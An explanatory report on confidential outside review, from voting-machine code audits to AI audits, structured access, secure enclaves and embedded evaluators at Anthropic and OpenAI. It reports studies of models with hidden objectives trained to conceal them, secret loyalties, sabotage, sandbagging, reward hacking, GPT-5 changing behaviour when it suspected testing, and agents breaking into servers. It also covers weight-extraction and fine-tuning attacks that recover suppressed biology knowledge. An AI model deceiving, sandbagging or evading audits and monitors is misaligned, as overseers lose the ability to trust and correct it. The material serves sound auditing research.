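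Michael Barr, a software engineer working for people suing Toyota, later led a second review. His team worked for more than a year in a guarded room in Maryland, with no internet connection and no phones. Barr concluded that if one software task stopped running, the driver could lose control of the throttle while several built-in protections failed to respond. He presented this finding in an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal 2007 crash. In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury decided on further damages.

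Barr's room was at least as restrictive as the one at Berkeley, yet his team found more than NASA had. His team had more time and could read the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor. According to Barr, NASA had not seen that code. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory had hardware protection against corrupted data. Reviewers who rely on a company's description of a part may rule out a fault too early.

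Toyota maintained that nobody had shown its software had caused a real crash, and Barr was a paid witness for the other side. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because his full report of about 800 pages remained confidential. They have his testimony and slides, but not most of the code behind his conclusions.

### Which restrictions are worth accepting

In these cases, requiring material to stay in the room did little to hinder the reviewers. But limits on what they could do there, or how long they could stay, made the reviews much weaker and protected few additional secrets.

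| Restriction | What it protects | Effect on the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline room with locked storage | The code, from theft and copying | Small, as at Berkeley and in the Toyota case |
| Tools may enter, but nothing may leave | The code | Small, if reviewers can choose the tools |
| Background checks on reviewers | Secrets, from competitors | Small, if the company must object quickly and give reasons |
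| Confidential annex | Details useful to attackers or competitors | Small, if the public part describes each flaw and its consequences |
| Destruction of all material at the end | The code, from later leaks | Moderate, because nobody can recheck the work |
| Handwritten notes only | The code, from copying | Severe for a large program |
| No building or running the program | Little, once reviewers can read the code | Severe, because reviewers can't test their conclusions |
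| A very large personal penalty | Secrets, by deterring leaks | Severe, if qualified experts decline the work |
| Company control over publication | Secrets, but also the company's reputation | Severe, because the public may never learn the result |

Destroying the material is easier to justify if a neutral party keeps a sealed copy. Reviewers could then return to it if the vendor disputed a finding or claimed to have fixed a flaw.

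A short delay before publication is also reasonable, because it gives the company time to fix any flaws the review finds. The agreement should set the publication date, and a company that wants more time should have to convince an independent party.

### The vendors' own programme

Voting-machine companies organised a confidential review themselves. In September 2023, ES&S, Hart InterCivic and Unisyn brought equipment to the first Election Security Research Forum, near Washington. The event originated in an industry group for sharing information about security threats. Vetted researchers spent about three days attacking ballot scanners, ballot-marking devices and electronic lists of voters. They agreed to report any flaws to the vendor and allow time to fix them before publishing.

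The researchers could talk to the companies' engineers, and they didn't have to buy surplus equipment or wait for a lawsuit. This was a big change from 2008, when Sequoia threatened legal action over an examination of its machines.

Three days is very little time, though. Even ten researchers working all three days would have put in only six person-weeks, or two per vendor. Halderman and Springall spent about 12 person-weeks on the Georgia equipment. The vendors had also volunteered and chosen which products to bring. Researchers at a forum like this can find flaws that need fixing, but a vendor couldn't use a clean result as evidence that its machines were secure.

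### Running white-box tests on the developer's servers

With de facto white-box access, an AI auditor tests a model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues call controlled arrangements like this "structured access".

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project led from Northeastern University, already runs such a service for academics. A researcher sends the project's servers a short program that reads or changes a model's activations. The servers run it alongside the model and return the results. The service can handle models with hundreds of billions of weights, which few universities could run themselves. But it hosts models whose weights are already public, so it hasn't had to keep them secret from its users.

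Keeping them secret is difficult because the results of white-box tests contain information about the weights, and even grey-box access can reveal some of it. At its last step, a language model computes a list of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary:

z = W × h

Here h is a list of d activations, W is the model's final table of weights, and z is the list of scores. The list may contain 100,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, but it is always a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. An outsider who collects more than d such lists can therefore find d by counting the independent directions among them. Developers often keep this number, the width of the model, secret.

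In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this fact to recover all of W, up to an unknown change of coordinates, for two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in fees. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. W is only a small part of a model, so the researchers couldn't have used it to run a copy of the model, but an auditor with full white-box access sees much more.

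A developer can reduce this risk by limiting how much data leaves its servers. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights and the auditor may export one gigabyte a day. Even if every exported byte revealed one weight, copying the model would take 1,000 days.

The same limit would stop the auditor from exporting raw activations in bulk. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, one token generates about 3.3 megabytes, and the auditor would reach the daily limit after about 300 tokens. But an auditor who trained a classifier on the server, for example to see whether the model represents a user's politics, could export the finished classifier for one layer in about 33 kilobytes. Like New Jersey's one-way rule, an export limit does little harm to the review if the auditor can bring in any tools and do the analysis on the server.

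Such a limit doesn't protect every secret. A way around the model's safeguards or an idea for training a better model may fit in one sentence. To protect these secrets, the developer has to rely on vetting, confidentiality agreements and logs. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and give auditors only the access their role requires.

The auditor has to trust the developer too. The tests run on the developer's servers, so the developer can see every question and could, in principle, return results from a different model. It can also use the questions to train its next model to pass the tests.

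### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read. It could let an auditor test a model without showing the developer the questions or seeing the weights. A typical test has four steps:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program that will run the test.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and signs a hash of it, using a key built into the chip.
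3. Each side checks the signature, then sends its secrets in encrypted form: the weights from the developer and the questions from the auditor.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. In place of secret material, they used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and a public set of biology questions. The pilot showed that the steps worked, but not that they would work for a large, secret model. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and expect that such tools will need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

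Computing speed may not be the main obstacle to confidential reviews that use protected hardware. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. FlashProve, the cryptographic alternative, however, needs at least 72 times the normal GPU time.

In exchange, both sides have to trust the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, using a device they built for under $1,000 and attached to the memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer has if it hosts the enclave in its own building. An auditor with secret questions, such as a government's tests of knowledge about weapons, would be safer using a data centre that neither side controls.

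Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than investigations. If both sides must approve every program beforehand, the auditor can't easily follow up a strange result, and the developer can refuse an awkward test. They could instead agree to let the auditor run any program but export only a limited amount of data. This would give the auditor much more freedom, but the developer would have to accept the risk that even a small export could contain something valuable.

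### Review rooms for AI

Lawyers already use secured computers to inspect AI training data. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed to examine its data at the company's San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access and with no recording devices in the room. The agreement's wording resembled that of the order in *Pickett*.

In a separate lawsuit, OpenAI gave *The New York Times* and other newspapers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. In November 2024, after the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the original file names and folders, and the newspapers said this forced them to redo much of the work. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, an auditor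 working on a company's computers needs a backup that the company can't alter.

A room for testing weights needs far more powerful computers than the desktop machines at Berkeley. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the auditor would need at least 13 chips just to load the model. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so in practice the auditor would need two servers, with 16 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $35,000 a month. A company able to train such a model could afford that, but it would strain a university's budget.

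Charnock and colleagues list physical safeguards that other industries already use, including document rooms, escorts and visitor checks. They warn that an AI company may lack staff with the time or experience to run them. They recommend appointing one person to coordinate the audit and adopting standard terms so that each new audit doesn't need its own negotiation. In New Jersey, the plaintiffs demanded the source code in March 2008 and got a protective order in late June, so it took about three months to agree on 30 days of access.

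## What AI auditors have found at each level of access

Nobody knew all the flaws in the voting machines, so nobody could say what share of the flaws a review had found. With AI models, researchers can run an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw, see whether auditors find it, and repeat the test with different levels of access.

### Anthropic's blind exercise

Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. They gave a language model a secret objective, which was to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They did this in three steps:

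1. They trained the model on made-up documents about research into reward models. According to these documents, reward models have 52 odd preferences, which language models learn to exploit.
2. They trained the model to act on some of these preferences. It then also acted on others that it knew only from the documents.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective when someone asked.

Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only black-box access and did not find it.

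The exercise is limited evidence for deeper access because it had only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, perhaps because it was less skilled or unlucky, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The exercise also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the three successful teams had both.

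A team can't play the same game twice, because it knows the answer after the first time. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to act as auditors and reported the results in July 2025 in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent that could chat with the model, examine its internals with interpretability tools and search its training data found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. In one successful run, the agent used interpretability tools to form the idea that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. Agents often fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When another program combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%.

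Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to the agents winning the game. This supports the result from the human teams. However, Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR doubted that either exercise reveals much about real audits. It called the result unsurprising because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, and the auditors could search the training data. METR was more concerned about rare or sophisticated misbehaviour.

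### A larger comparison of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. All the models then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

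The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. It could make ten guesses at the end of each audit, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Tools the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, having it write the user's messages, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
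| The same three techniques, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| A white-box tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent did best with black-box tools. Averaged over all 56 models, white-box tools made little difference. They helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly less successful.

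Access to a model's internals did help in some individual cases. One model criticised AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 audits of the easiest version. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features people can often name. The features pointed to regulation, so the agent asked about it. It succeeded in 14 with an "activation oracle", a second model that describes activations in words. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two improved black-box tools.

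Another model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation helped the agent detect this, while white-box tools did not. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

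The most successful black-box tools often don't work through an ordinary chat window, because they involve writing the start of the model's reply or turning off the chat format. A developer can allow both without revealing any weights, but would also have to let the auditor send many requests.

### Why looking inside helped so little

The white-box tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent couldn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Anti-dishonesty steering, the white-box tool in the table, often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

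Sheshadri and colleagues had to put the output of some white-box tools through several rounds of filtering before the agent could use it. A more capable agent or an experienced person might do better with the same information. The tests also used one main base model, and the behaviours planted in it may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in ordinary training.

The results show only that current interpretability tools give a fairly weak automated auditor little help in finding an unknown problem, not that access to the weights is useless. An auditor who already suspects a specific problem has an easier task. In Casper and colleagues' example of political pandering, the auditor knows which two groups of users to compare.

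### When conversation is enough, and when it fails

Anthropic also tested the process it uses to audit its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit, and a researcher who had two hours to judge the models classified all five correctly.

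The automated summary had identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the tester averaged thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Here the auditor needed reading time more than access to the model's internals, partly because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide what they were doing.

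Talking to the model was far less useful for finding a narrower fault. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to secretly favour one politician. In test conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them about 70% of the time. In other conversations, they behaved normally.

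Auditors who did not know the politician's name never uncovered the models' loyalty with any of five black-box techniques, even when they knew what kind of user to imitate. One technique was having the model write the user's messages. When auditors knew the name, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts on one of the models. An automated tester also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without the name.

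The training data gave the loyalty away. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything worrying, and it picked out planted ones even when they were a small part of the data, though with more false alarms. At the lowest level they tested, 3.125%, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one planted conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.03125)^100 ≈ 0.96

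Real sabotage could be much more diluted. Lamerton and Roger cite a study in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If someone hid 250 documents among 100 million, a sample of 100 would have a one in 4,000 chance of including any of them. The auditor would have to screen the whole collection and know that the developer had handed over all of it.

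### Training the model further

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, or train it to refuse dangerous requests. An auditor then has to find out whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Che, Casper and colleagues compared two ways of checking this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight methods to a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Counting partly trained versions and one model from an earlier study, they had 65 models.

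They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights. The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. The table shows the results for three of the better methods.

| Suppression method | Correct answers after suppression | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the internals |
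| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |

An auditor who tried only prompts on the first model would have concluded that the knowledge was almost entirely gone. Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, for at most 16 training steps, restored most of it. The model could hardly have learned so much biology from so little training, so it must have kept the knowledge. One suppression method mostly resisted fine-tuning, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

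Fine-tuning can also help auditors estimate how well a model would withstand prompts they haven't thought of, because if fine-tuning can't recover a dangerous ability, a prompt probably can't either. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much ability as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that the researchers defending the models had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

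But a model that fails the fine-tuning test may still be safe as a product if customers can't change its weights, since prompts extracted almost nothing from the first model in the table. If a model's weights are public, however, anyone can try to attack it by fine-tuning. Che and colleagues found much the same pattern when they attacked nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. All nine came from one small base model, though, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger ones.

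A model might also underperform on purpose. In an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to do this and a second team tried to identify them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report that the second team could not reliably tell these models from harmless ones. Black-box methods missed some of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged some harmless ones. Detectors that used the models' internal activations were more promising, but harmless quirks could mislead them too.

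Fine-tuning on correct answers brought out the hidden ability in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so a better score did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. Fine-tuning is therefore more useful for measuring what a model can do than for judging whether it was hiding something. An auditor who only has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release may not need to know whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities might be harder to bring out in models that learn to underperform by themselves than in the ones in their exercise.

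### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's written reasoning, or none of it, so an auditor needs special access to read the original. METR had this access for some of its tests of GPT-5 before OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes METR's three-week evaluation. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to copy itself and survive outside the company's control, or to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities.

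The third conclusion depended partly on the model's reasoning, since a low score alone doesn't show whether a model tried its best. METR had another AI model check 789 runs for deliberate underperformance, and the checker found no clear evidence of it. If the checker missed nothing and the runs were typical, the 3/n rule would put the true rate below about 0.4%. The reasoning also exposed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

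But the runs may not have been typical, because GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When METR's staff read some of its reasoning themselves, they found that it occasionally changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was taking. In one run it correctly named METR and the exact task, though in others it guessed wrong.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had limited access to GPT-5's reasoning and found the same problem. In situations designed to tempt it, GPT-5 acted deceptively about 4% of the time, compared with 8% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. In the runs where it deceived, it was less likely to mention that it might be in a test. This correlation suggests that GPT-5 behaved better when it suspected a test, but doesn't prove it. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo would have seen the lower rate but would not have had this reason to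 doubt that GPT-5 was less deceptive.

OpenAI has also compared automated monitors given different access to the same behaviour. Results it added to the system card in April 2026 show that monitors that could read GPT-5's reasoning were substantially more informative than those that saw only its actions and final answers. But in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows.

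### What METR had to take on trust

Reasoning is useful evidence only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make it look harmless. METR couldn't learn this from the model's answers, so it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI attested, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities
- it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning
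- it knew of no tools or techniques that would drastically improve the model's results
- it had no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main findings.

METR said this information made it much more confident than in earlier evaluations. But if the second statement was wrong, the 789 clean runs would be much weaker evidence.

OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR said the published version left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He said the omissions did not affect the conclusions.

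METR also pointed out a limit that deeper access to the finished model would not have removed. Some of the risks it studied arise when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals the weights. If METR had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would have passed before it received the model.

Auditors have since received more access. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model, the model's unedited reasoning, a version called "railfree", and new answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the published account.

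### Reviewing documents without testing the model

METR has also reviewed safety reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. In the first, from 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. From August to October, METR checked this argument using the unredacted report, an internal review of it, samples of test data and written answers from Anthropic. METR ran no new tests for the review, though it had measured the models' abilities before.

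METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found weaknesses in the argument for it. Anthropic relied on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might be simple, because the model could learn not to write about it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After both sides revised their documents, three significant and nine minor problems remained.

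Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction shows that a company can be mistaken about its own training even when it is cooperating with an auditor. OpenAI had given METR a similar assurance about GPT-5 a few months earlier, though Anthropic's correction doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong.

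METR also tried to check the written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. But because it had both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, it could confirm that Anthropic had marked every redaction and that its reasons for them were justified on balance.

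In May 2026, METR published a more critical review of part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A survey about use of the model had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

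METR could find all these faults from documents, just as Freeman found by reading Ciber's reports that they were too thin, but it could not tell from the documents alone whether the model was safe. It said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

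## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied on what the company sent and its answers to questions. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with some of the access its staff have, and may find problems that nobody thought to mention. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026. OpenAI's had barely begun by early December, so most of the evidence about how embedding works comes from METR's time at Anthropic.

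### Why testing the finished model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's records of the attack, but only afterwards.

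METR pointed out after testing GPT-5 that evaluators also receive a finished model too late to act on risks from the developer's internal use of it. For example, a model that helps to build its successor could sabotage the successor or set up unauthorised copies of itself.

Other risks depend on the company as much as on the model. For example, its monitoring may not cover every place where its agents run, or staff may react badly to a warning. An auditor could examine the model's weights thoroughly without finding either problem.

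Apollo Research's remaining reason for embedding evaluators is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as GPT-5 sometimes did. An embedded evaluator can read records of work the model did before the evaluator arrived. The model may still have taken that work for a test, but it had less reason to.

Two short exercises in 2026 support the case for inside access. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities. These monitoring systems are separate from the models, so sending questions to a chatbot would not have tested them properly.

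### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. He compared the idea to banking, where regulators' staff sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers "No" to the question in the title.

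Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could partner with an auditor without letting anyone see its internal records.

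The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its new pilots as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and thinks the company may be retreating from it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilots as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

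### What the evaluators got

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

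A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that develops interpretability tools. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

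The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms the evaluators described themselves.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Six people | Six people | Team members whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a more complete assessment intended for early 2027 |
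| What they can examine | Internal tools and information, with "employee-like" access | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within set rules | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected internal evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | Public reports, including an account of the limits on the work | Transluce's own report, with possible redactions and nothing about internal-only models |

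Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the broadest of the OpenAI pilots in the table. The team will study whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them or their successors. It will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether someone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. If all six team members work full time, the project will take 24 person-months, 50% more than the attack on the AVC Advantage took.

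Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access it will have is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce's staff will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted). They can use some of their own tools. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

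Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so people outside management can see what the public version leaves out, though the committee still belongs to the organisation under review.

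The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce will have at least one such model to examine, and the main argument for embedding evaluators is that dangerous behaviour may appear in models before release. If Transluce finds such behaviour, the committee will learn the details, but Transluce can't publish them. Transluce may say publicly that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, which would at least warn readers.

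OpenAI's protocols also cover evaluators' discussions with employees and the use of attestation, a formal statement that something is true. An attestation can stand in for a record that an evaluator can't see, but it is weaker evidence. Anthropic had to correct its assurance about training pressure on its models' reasoning after METR asked for details. Frank conversations with staff can expose such errors, but OpenAI's employees have a reason to be careful. The company dismissed three safety employees, two of whom linked their dismissal to their contacts with outsiders.

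Evaluators have begun to standardise how they report the terms they work under. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. It can't force a company to meet these conditions, but it makes a missing one easier to spot. If all four evaluators at OpenAI used it, readers could compare their reports without piecing together the terms from four separate announcements.

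### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

In its largest piece of embedded work so far, METR studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model helps build the next one, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than expected, and outsiders would have less time to check each model.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

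METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began two months before Anthropic announced the six embedded staff. It took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, or roughly 28 person-weeks, which is more than twice the time Trail of Bits spent on Voatz's code.

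METR held about 15 interviews and received internal Anthropic data on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It also received benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Casper and colleagues call this kind of access "outside-the-box", and it left METR dependent on Anthropic's figures.

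The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 means that if the index rose by 10 points a year before that date, it rose by 19 points a year afterward.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
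| Same data, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of METR's team, using all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are. METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

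The unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's earlier published estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Those models also made a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely than a single jump. Someone with only the public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

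METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2, so without AI the company would be working at 1.2 times its old speed.

In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run. METR gave the poll results little weight.

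The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can grade. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention this limit. METR's figure also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025. If its fastest sustained rate had been 20% above the average METR used, a doubling of that average would be only a 1.67-fold increase over the fastest rate.

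### What Anthropic's public report left out

In August 2026, while METR was already at work, Anthropic published a risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

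METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

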